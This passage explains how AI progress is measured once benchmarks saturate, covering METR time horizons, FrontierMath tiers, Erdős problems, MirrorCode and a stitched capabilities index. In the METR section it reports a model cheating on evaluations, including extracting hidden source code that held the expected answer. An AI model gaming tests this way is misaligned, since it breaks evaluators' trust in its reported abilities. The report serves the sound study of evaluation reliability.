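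The narrower confidence intervals also leave out error in the task lengths. They account for chance in which tasks are in the suite and how each run turns out, but they treat every task's length as exactly known. The error in those lengths probably grew, because the original suite had measured human times for six of its 14 long tasks, while Time Horizon 1.1 has them for only five of 31. METR estimated the other 26.

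Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and used up most of the added range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the number literally, since the suite was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. As in the hypothetical example, the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. It runs from well under one working day to more than eight, which is enough to show that the model can handle substantial tasks but gives little indication of how far its ability goes.

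With so few long tasks, details of the fit that hardly affected earlier models became important. One was the regularization penalty that METR corrected in March 2026, which had made every fitted line slightly too flat. The correction of up to 20% fell mainly on recent models, and the two systems in the first table show why. If the penalty makes each line a tenth flatter, pivoting around the midpoint between the two task lengths, the weaker system's horizon rises from 61 to 64 minutes, or 4%, because its crossing point is close to the pivot. The stronger system's horizon rises from 19 to 23 hours, or 23%. For very weak models, whose crossing point lies on the other side of the pivot, the penalty made the horizon too short.

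The March note from METR describes several other choices that affect Claude Opus 4.6.

- **Failures on easy tasks.** The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. To accommodate those failures, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which pushes the 50% point out. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.
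- **The shape of the curve.** Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about two. METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.
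- **A handful of tasks.** Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models changed by only 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from the five machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in half of its runs or fewer, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

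Almost all these results lie within the published interval, and METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The RE-Bench result supports this view, because a few optimisation problems can add almost five hours to a horizon, which makes the result depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite. METR regards the high scores on these problems as legitimate, so the model may be very good at optimisation.

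On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public page and noted that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current suite. Sixteen hours is two working days, about half the length of the longest task. A higher measurement is still good evidence that a system can do most of the tasks in the suite, but it can't show how much further the system could go. If two systems measured 20 and 40 hours, the difference would not reliably show that one is better than the other.

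In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the measured horizon also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. A suite with few long tasks is especially sensitive to how cheating is treated. If the stronger system in the first table had cheated on three of its 30 eight-hour tasks, counting those three as failures would lower its success rate from 65% to 55% and its horizon from 43 hours to 11.

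### What it costs to extend the range

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but METR then has to pay skilled people to attempt them so it can measure how long they take. Suppose it wanted 30 tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful attempts at each, and half of all attempts failed after taking as long as the successes. That would require 7,200 hours of work, nearly three times the 2,529 hours METR collected for its whole original study. Doubling the length of the tasks would double the cost. People may also fail more often on longer tasks, and a failed attempt costs money without adding to the average METR uses as the task's length.

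Testing the AI systems takes time too. METR runs each model six times on every task, roughly a thousand runs in all. This could in theory take about a day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs that may involve cheating. When METR posted the 16-hour notice, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

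Estimating task lengths is much cheaper than timing people. A researcher, sometimes with an expert's help, judges how long a person would need. METR checked such estimates on tasks that people had also completed. About 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, which METR approximated by the average of the measured times. A task rated at 16 hours could therefore easily take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. Measured times are also noisy, and 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of about three. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise. On METR's assumptions, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6.

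Random errors in the ratings probably make the longest horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the ratings, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The results suggested that correcting for the errors might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

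Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. This is about as large as METR's possible correction for noise, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors in separate tasks partly average out. But an error in the same direction on every task, if it were as large as the typical difference between people, would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

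Comparisons over time are more reliable, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. In all the variations that ErnestScribbler tried, doubling times changed by less than 10%. The main exception would be an error that grows with task length. For example, METR might have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

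Writing the tasks is a separate expense from timing them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out the economics in a simple formal model. In their model, an item's power to distinguish the leading systems is

φ(D − C) × (1 − z)

D is the item's difficulty and C is the ability of the leading systems. φ peaks at zero, so an item is most useful when its difficulty matches their ability. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the item leaks into training data or developers tune their systems to it. As C rises, old items become less useful, and only harder ones can usefully replace them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write harder items. On that assumption, the cost of keeping a benchmark useful also rises at an increasing rate as AI improves.

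A more direct reason to accept the assumption for METR's tasks is that METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time, while the cost of timing people is proportional to the time itself. Each doubling of human time therefore adds the same amount of difficulty but doubles the cost of timing a task, even if experts are plentiful and their hourly pay never changes.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that private organisations will spend too little on benchmarks. A good benchmark helps competitors, customers and regulators as well as the organisation that paid for it. Because that organisation receives only a share of the total benefit, it will stop investing when another dollar returns it less than a dollar, even though that dollar might still bring far more to everyone combined. This is the standard argument about public goods, and it fits METR's suite well, since forecasters use the results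 without paying for the tasks.

Their evidence on pay is weaker. It comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The quarter who did the hardest tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the quarter who did the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This shows that difficult evaluation work pays better, but it doesn't show how much it costs to write a problem that the best AI systems can't solve. Even a 50% premium would matter less than task length, since going from 8-hour to 40-hour tasks multiplies the hours by five.

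### The November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR would have to build new ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new suite, TH2, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, along with an assessment of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The paper's full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

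According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, two and a half times the limit METR set for its previous suite six months earlier.

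METR got most of this extra range by estimating how long tasks take people, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If these are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task rated at 40 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. A horizon based on many tasks is less uncertain than the rating of any one of them if the errors are independent. But the same few researchers may overestimate or underestimate all the very long tasks. A shared error of a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

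The week-long figure is therefore good evidence that the leading models have moved well beyond the old suite, and a rough guide to how far. Comparisons among models tested on the new suite are safer than comparisons with models tested only on the old one. Even the much smaller change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

The assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans may also not hold for longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Nobody designed the suite to have this flat stretch, and there could be another among tasks that take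 days. If so, a small improvement in ability would lengthen the horizon enormously. Fithian recommends publishing horizons with plots that would show such irregularities, especially as suites add longer tasks.

### Learning more from solved tasks

Another option is to keep the old tasks and look more closely at how models solve them. Two models may both repair a program correctly, one with a short, direct fix and the other after many mistakes. Both count equally toward a pass rate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this approach in an October 2026 experiment on transcripts, the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

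The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used the previous half-year's models as references and tried to predict the ability of eight new models. An item counted as saturated if the three most capable reference models had all solved it. They gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to saturated items. To check the predictions, they measured each new model's actual ability on the remaining, harder items with item response theory.

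The study compared four methods with a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models. Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the baseline had a mean squared error of 1.37. Simple features such as transcript length reduced the error to 0.86. Numerical representations of the text and an AI judge that scored one transcript at a time each gave 1.01. An AI judge that compared two transcripts had an error of 0.26 and was the only method with a statistically significant advantage over the baseline across all four fields, though its results varied by field.

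| Field | Baseline error | Error with paired comparisons | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | No |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | No |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Yes |

The strongest results were in coding and cybersecurity, the fields closest to METR's tasks. Hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the error in science, coding and cybersecurity. This is a problem because AI companies often withhold the reasoning of their best models. Still, paired comparisons beat the baseline on coding for all six such models tested with hidden reasoning, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

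The method was less dependable over a longer period. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could go back to early 2024, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests. The worst failure came in early 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose ability the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the text's unfamiliar style could explain only part of the error.

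In the main tests, the error in the paired comparisons did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best reference model, so greater ability alone did not cause this problem. The method seems to work for models that improve in familiar ways, but it can fail when a new kind of training changes how they solve problems.

Such comparisons might help METR rank models that solve nearly every task in its suite, but METR would still have to convert the resulting ability scores into hours. The comparisons would also be hard to use for long without new tasks. The researchers knew the reference models' abilities from results on harder items, and no harder items are available once models can solve the hardest ones that exist. A forecaster could use the abilities predicted for one half-year as the references for the next, but any errors would carry over, and the forecaster could detect them only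 with harder tasks.

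## Expert problem sets graded by difficulty

Timing people on week-long tasks costs so much that METR mostly estimates the times instead. It costs less to ask experts which problems are harder. A benchmark's makers can group problems that experts judge to be similarly difficult into tiers, then add a harder tier when AI systems begin to master the existing ones. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems.

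### How FrontierMath works

The Chinese technology site 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), describes the tiers roughly as follows.

| Tier | Level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, but with more advanced tools allowed |
| 2 | Problems for advanced graduate students |
| 3 | Exploratory research problems of the kind that doctoral students meet early on |
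| 4 | Short research projects |

Epoch AI released the first three tiers of FrontierMath in November 2024, with 300 problems from more than 60 mathematicians. It added Tier 4, with 50 problems, in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. Each spent some weeks on a question in their own field and condensed the result into a problem that a program could mark. After corrections in June 2026, Tiers 1 to 3 hold 295 problems and Tier 4 holds 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 are public, and the published scores come from the remaining 285 and 41.

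A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. A system can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a Tier 4 contributor, the main constraint on the writers was that the answer had to be one exact number of at least about 20 digits, which rules out blind guessing. Epoch AI also accepts other mathematical objects as answers.

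This makes marking cheap and objective, but nobody checks the reasoning. When Tier 4 appeared, AI systems had solved only three of its problems, all by relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

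OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, including 28 of the 48 private ones in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares results on those 28 with results on the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 (25%). There is therefore no sign that access helped, though eight solutions are not much evidence.

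### Scores by tier

The table gives leading scores at several dates. The last three use the corrected problems.

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Leading models | under 2% | – |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6% |
| October 2025 | Best single run on each set | 29% | 13% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 90% |
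| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

The July 2025 score comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). The May 2026 score comes from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research mathematics.

Experts greatly underestimated how fast these scores would rise. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might take several years to solve the Tier 3 problems. Epoch AI wrote that some Tier 4 problems might stay unsolved by AI for decades. By September 2026, fourteen months after Tier 4 appeared, AI systems had solved every problem in it at least once.

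Counting the problems that any system has ever solved can give an early warning, because problems that one system solves occasionally are good candidates for later systems to solve reliably. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the best single run solved 29% of the problems, but all runs together solved 57%. However, this count can only rise, and it rises faster when people run more attempts, so it doesn't measure any one system's ability.

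### What tiers add to a single pass rate

Suppose a benchmark has three tiers of equal size, A, B and C, with difficulties of 0, 4 and 8 on the logistic scale and a discrimination of 1. Suppose also that the best system's ability is 0 in the first year and rises by two units a year. Each tier's curve then levels off as the next one starts to rise.

| Year | Tier A | Tier B | Tier C | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
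| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |

Every year, the score on at least one tier is far enough from both 0% and 100% to separate systems. A forecaster can also predict when systems will solve half of a given tier. Systems reach that point in year 1 for tier A and year 3 for tier B, so year 5 is a natural guess for tier C, and it is correct here.

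The pass rate for the whole set also rises almost evenly, but only because the tiers are evenly spaced. If C's difficulty were 12 instead of 8, the overall pass rate would go from 49% in year 3 to 63%, 67% and 71% in the next three years. Progress would seem to slow sharply, although ability was still rising as fast. Separate scores for each tier would show the cause, since systems would have finished A and B and barely started on C.

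The forecaster could not tell how long tier C will last, because the experts rated C harder than B without saying how much harder. In year 4, a system would solve about six of the 50 tier C items if their difficulty were 8, and probably none if it were 12. A score of zero would fit a difficulty of 20 just as well. The forecaster can estimate the gap only after systems begin to solve tier C items.

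Results on FrontierMath's Tier 4 illustrate this kind of forecast. In July 2025, o4-mini solved 3 of 48 problems, and in October GPT-5 Pro solved 6. The log-odds of solving a problem rose from −2.7 to −1.9, and a straight line through these two values reaches a 50% solve rate around the end of May 2026. AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems that month.

The forecast's apparent accuracy was partly luck. The line would have reached 50% in late September 2026 if GPT-5 Pro had solved five problems, and in late March if it had solved seven. The systems also worked under different conditions. AI co-mathematician used its own tools and had no limit on how much text it could generate.

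The October 2025 scores also suggest that Tier 4 was not much harder than Tiers 1 to 3. The scores of 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 13% on Tier 4 are only about one unit apart in log-odds, compared with four in the hypothetical example. Scores rose by about one unit every four months that summer and autumn, so Tier 4, which Epoch AI called extreme, may have added only months to the benchmark's useful life. This comparison is rough because Tiers 1 to 3 cover a mixture of difficulties.

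### Problems with the tiers themselves

Problems that are harder for people may not be equally harder for AI. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses two sets of results for OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI found a higher success rate on Tier 1 than on the harder Tiers 2 and 3, but OpenAI reported very similar scores on Tier 3 and on the whole set. Epoch AI thought the results might differ because OpenAI used better supporting software or more computing power, or because the two tests used different problems.

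Small tiers also give coarse scores. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 90% to 83%, a gap of three problems that could easily be chance. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs, but only four were the same in both.

Errors in the problems are more serious because they can stop any system from reaching 100%. After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. The June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

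If no system could get credit for those 19, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was about 62%. AI co-mathematician's 48% would then be about three quarters of that maximum, and systems would have passed the halfway point on the sound problems before May. Some of the errors may have been minor, so the maximum could have been higher. But at least part of the jump from 48% in May to 83% in the summer probably came from improvements to the problems rather than to the systems.

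### Problems that nobody has solved

In January 2026, Epoch AI then announced FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The collection started with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July.

The problems have no answer key, so each comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem required a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a pattern of symmetries called the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly check whether a polynomial qualifies, but no known method could find one.

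Open Problems sorts its problems into four tiers by how important a solution would be, not by how hard it is to find. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the tiers by how other mathematicians would react to a solution.

| Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with this as a typical piece of work |
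| Major advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know |

The contributors to the pilot also estimated how long the mathematician best suited to a problem would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of solving it. Their estimates ranged from one to four weeks at the low end to three to ten years at the high end. Ten years is about 20,000 working hours, or 500 times as long as a 40-hour software task. But the contributors generally warned that these guesses might be no better than noise, and nobody can check them by timing people, because the problems are unsolved.

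Some of the problems may also have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates 10 to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form. The maximum score on 50 problems would then be between 30 and 45, and nobody knows which problems are unsolvable.

Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for Open Problems. Once someone publishes a solution, later systems can look it up, so Epoch AI retires the problem, and a second system can't show that it would have solved it too. The collection is therefore good evidence of what AI can do at all, but it doesn't reliably show how two systems compare or how fast they are improving.

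Epoch AI has repaired the list many times. According to the changelog on the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath*, it removed a problem that had an AI-generated solution in March 2026, after deciding that no solution to the problem would be publishable in its own right. In July it removed two more because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch AI had used one of these, about untying knots, as its example of a breakthrough in January.

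Credit for a solution can also be hard to assign. In August, a team of mathematicians using AI solved the M₂₃ problem, which Epoch AI had listed as a major advance. One of them said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply. Epoch AI first recorded a human solution, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve alone. A forecaster counting AI solutions would get different totals before and after that change.

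### Restoring a score with formal proofs

FrontierMath Erdős has some of the advantages that Open Problems lacks. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and difficult of the 652 that remained open. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

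Disproofs count, so a false conjecture is still a solvable item. Because the list and budget are fixed, results can be reported as an ordinary pass rate. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and four other models solved none. A drawback of the format is that a system may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Further attempts, some with larger budgets, showed that the conjectures varied in difficulty even though one expert had selected them for being hard. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, it failed in all 172 attempts. Bloom's selection gives little indication of which of the 68 a model could solve, and even a tier consisting entirely of famous unsolved problems can contain some that a current model solves every time.

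### Is there a ceiling above the open problems?

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom had chosen the conjectures for their difficulty, and a quarter of them were solved in about two months. Many of the solutions came from a single set of AI-generated proofs that OpenAI released on 6 October.

That release also shows why the choice of problems matters. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. A forecaster can't infer a trend from these success rates without knowing how hard each set of problems was.

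*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) took a broader sample, ranking open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. Of the 100 most-studied problems, 32 were resolved by AI or with heavy AI assistance in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The 32 included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

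| Rank by mentions | Problems resolved since May 2026 | Yearly rate per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 60% |

The rate was roughly the same throughout the ranking and highest for the top ten. It should have been lowest at the top if the most-studied problems were also the hardest for AI. Binder suggests that this pattern may reflect luck or the extra effort that AI companies put into famous problems. Even so, it is evidence against using fame or importance as a proxy for difficulty, for example by treating the tiers of Open Problems as difficulty levels.

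Unsolved mathematics has no visible ceiling, because many problems remain and mathematicians can always pose more, but any particular list can run out. At the rates in the table, about half of the remaining problems in Binder's list of 300 would be solved within another year. New problems would be poor replacements at first, because old problems are known to be hard only from good mathematicians' failed attempts to solve them, and new ones would not have that history.

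Mathematicians can avoid some of this uncertainty by using problems that they have just solved but not yet published. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten such problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the proofs. The best system solved nine problems, and at least one other solved the tenth. These problems therefore also leave little room to measure further improvement, and each new round needs new problems and new grading.

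### MirrorCode and partial success

Software tasks can show partial success in more detail than mathematics problems, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The system can run the original program, read the documentation and study example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the system never sees while it works.

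Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test. The leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and each system attempts every version three times. Each of these 90 attempts is worth about one percentage point. But attempts at the same program are likely to succeed or fail together, so the score's precision is closer to that of a 15-item test, where each item is worth almost seven points.

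Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* shows what strict marking leaves out. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer between two and 17 weeks without AI. The best AI versions of gotree passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the one they failed involved an unusual use of a minor command. Epoch AI considers these versions nearly perfect, but they count as failures under the strict rule.

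The share of tests passed would be a finer measure, but not necessarily a better one, because a tiny change in it can mean a large change in the chance of a fully correct result, as with multi-digit addition. If a program's independent chance of passing each of 2,001 tests rose from 99.9% to 99.99%, its chance of passing them all would rise from 14% to 82%. In practice, one bug can cause many tests to fail, and many tests may cover the same easy function, so a program that passes 90% of them isn't necessarily 90% finished.

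Program size might provide the finer scale that the scores lack. MirrorCode sorts its programs into small, medium and large, and size can be measured in lines of code, which have a true zero and no maximum. Larger programs already exist, so nobody would have to write them for the test. One could estimate the program size at which a system succeeds half the time, much as METR does with the time tasks take humans. But MirrorCode has only 25 programs, too few for a good estimate, and a short program full of intricate rules may be harder to copy than a long, repetitive one.

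## Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Each benchmark described so far distinguishes between systems over only part of the capability range that interests forecasters. Stitching covers more of that range by placing several benchmarks on one scale. It relies on systems tested on more than one benchmark, because a system's scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one give some idea of how much harder the second is.

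Epoch AI uses stitching to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number with no maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers co-wrote the paper. Unlike METR's time horizon, the index doesn't require measuring how long people take to do tasks, and it mostly reuses scores others have already collected.

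### Fitting every ability and difficulty together

The basic equation is the logistic curve of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

The slope depends largely on how much the items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly once models reach that level, and if they range from easy to very hard, scores rise slowly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model has to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

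The program estimates how good each model is and how hard each benchmark is from the scores alone. It does not use release dates, computing power or human time. In the paper's version, it starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have had.

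The scale's zero is arbitrary, as on any ability scale of this kind. Its unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one index point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

By June 2026, the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. For a model tested at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses only the best score on each benchmark. This slightly favours models tested more often, since the best of five noisy results tends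 to be higher than the best of two.

Scores also need correcting for known errors in a benchmark, which would otherwise make the benchmark appear harder in the fit than it is. Epoch AI therefore rescales scores on the original FrontierMath to allow for its faulty problems. With 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 faulty, and no credit given for those, a score of 29% would become 51%.

Fitting average scores rather than answers to individual questions lets the index include benchmarks without published per-question results. The drawback is that a benchmark's weight no longer depends on how many questions it has. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but contributes one score per model, the same as a 50-question test. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

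### A worked example of stitching

Suppose three models have been tested on benchmarks A and B, but only Model 2 has taken both. Each benchmark has a slope of 1. Benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, and the difficulty of B is unknown.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Ability | Ability if Model 2 scored 97% on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 95% | 50% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
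| Model 3 | – | 88% | 4.9 | 5.5 |

A score of 73% has log-odds of about 1, so Model 1 is about one unit above A's difficulty. Model 2 scores 95% on A, so its ability is about 3. Since Model 2 scores 50% on B, B's difficulty must also be about 3. Model 3 scores 88% on B, which puts it about two units above B's difficulty, so its ability is about 5. Models 1 and 3 share no test, but the scale places them about four units apart.

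Now suppose Model 2 had scored 97% on A instead of 95%, a difference of eight correct answers on a 400-item test. Its estimated ability, B's estimated difficulty and Model 3's estimated ability would all rise by about half a unit, even though nobody had tested Model 3 again. A similar change in the middle of the range matters much less. If Model 2 had scored 52% on B, Model 3's estimated ability would have fallen by only 0.08.

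The join between the two benchmarks is weak because it depends on one score near the ceiling. A second model that took both tests would strengthen it, especially if its scores were further from the extremes. Suppose Model 4 scored 82% on A and 18% on B, which also implies a difficulty of about 3 for B. If both tests have 400 items and every item counts equally, the change in Model 2's score from 95% to 97% would then move Model 3 by only about 0.15.

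Errors also build up with each join. With 400 items per test, the original join has a standard error of about 0.25 from chance alone. A chain of five such joins with independent errors would have a standard error of about 0.56. The distance between two models from neighbouring years is therefore usually known more precisely than the distance between the first and last models on a chart.

### Turning index points into scores and hours

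An index value of 160 means little on its own, but a reader who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can convert it into an expected score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but because their slopes differ, a model at 160 should score about 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI. Actual scores scatter around these values. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, with an index value of 142 and scores of 78% on the OTIS competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

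The same curve can convert a single score into a rough index value, but the estimate is less precise near the benchmark's ceiling. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 corresponds to an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. The curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same scatter in scores produces about five times as much uncertainty about ability. Extending the calculation to GPT-6 Astra's 98% gives about 181, give or take 10. These figures assume that scores scatter equally at every level. Actual scores tend to scatter less near the ceiling, so the figures overstate the uncertainty there.

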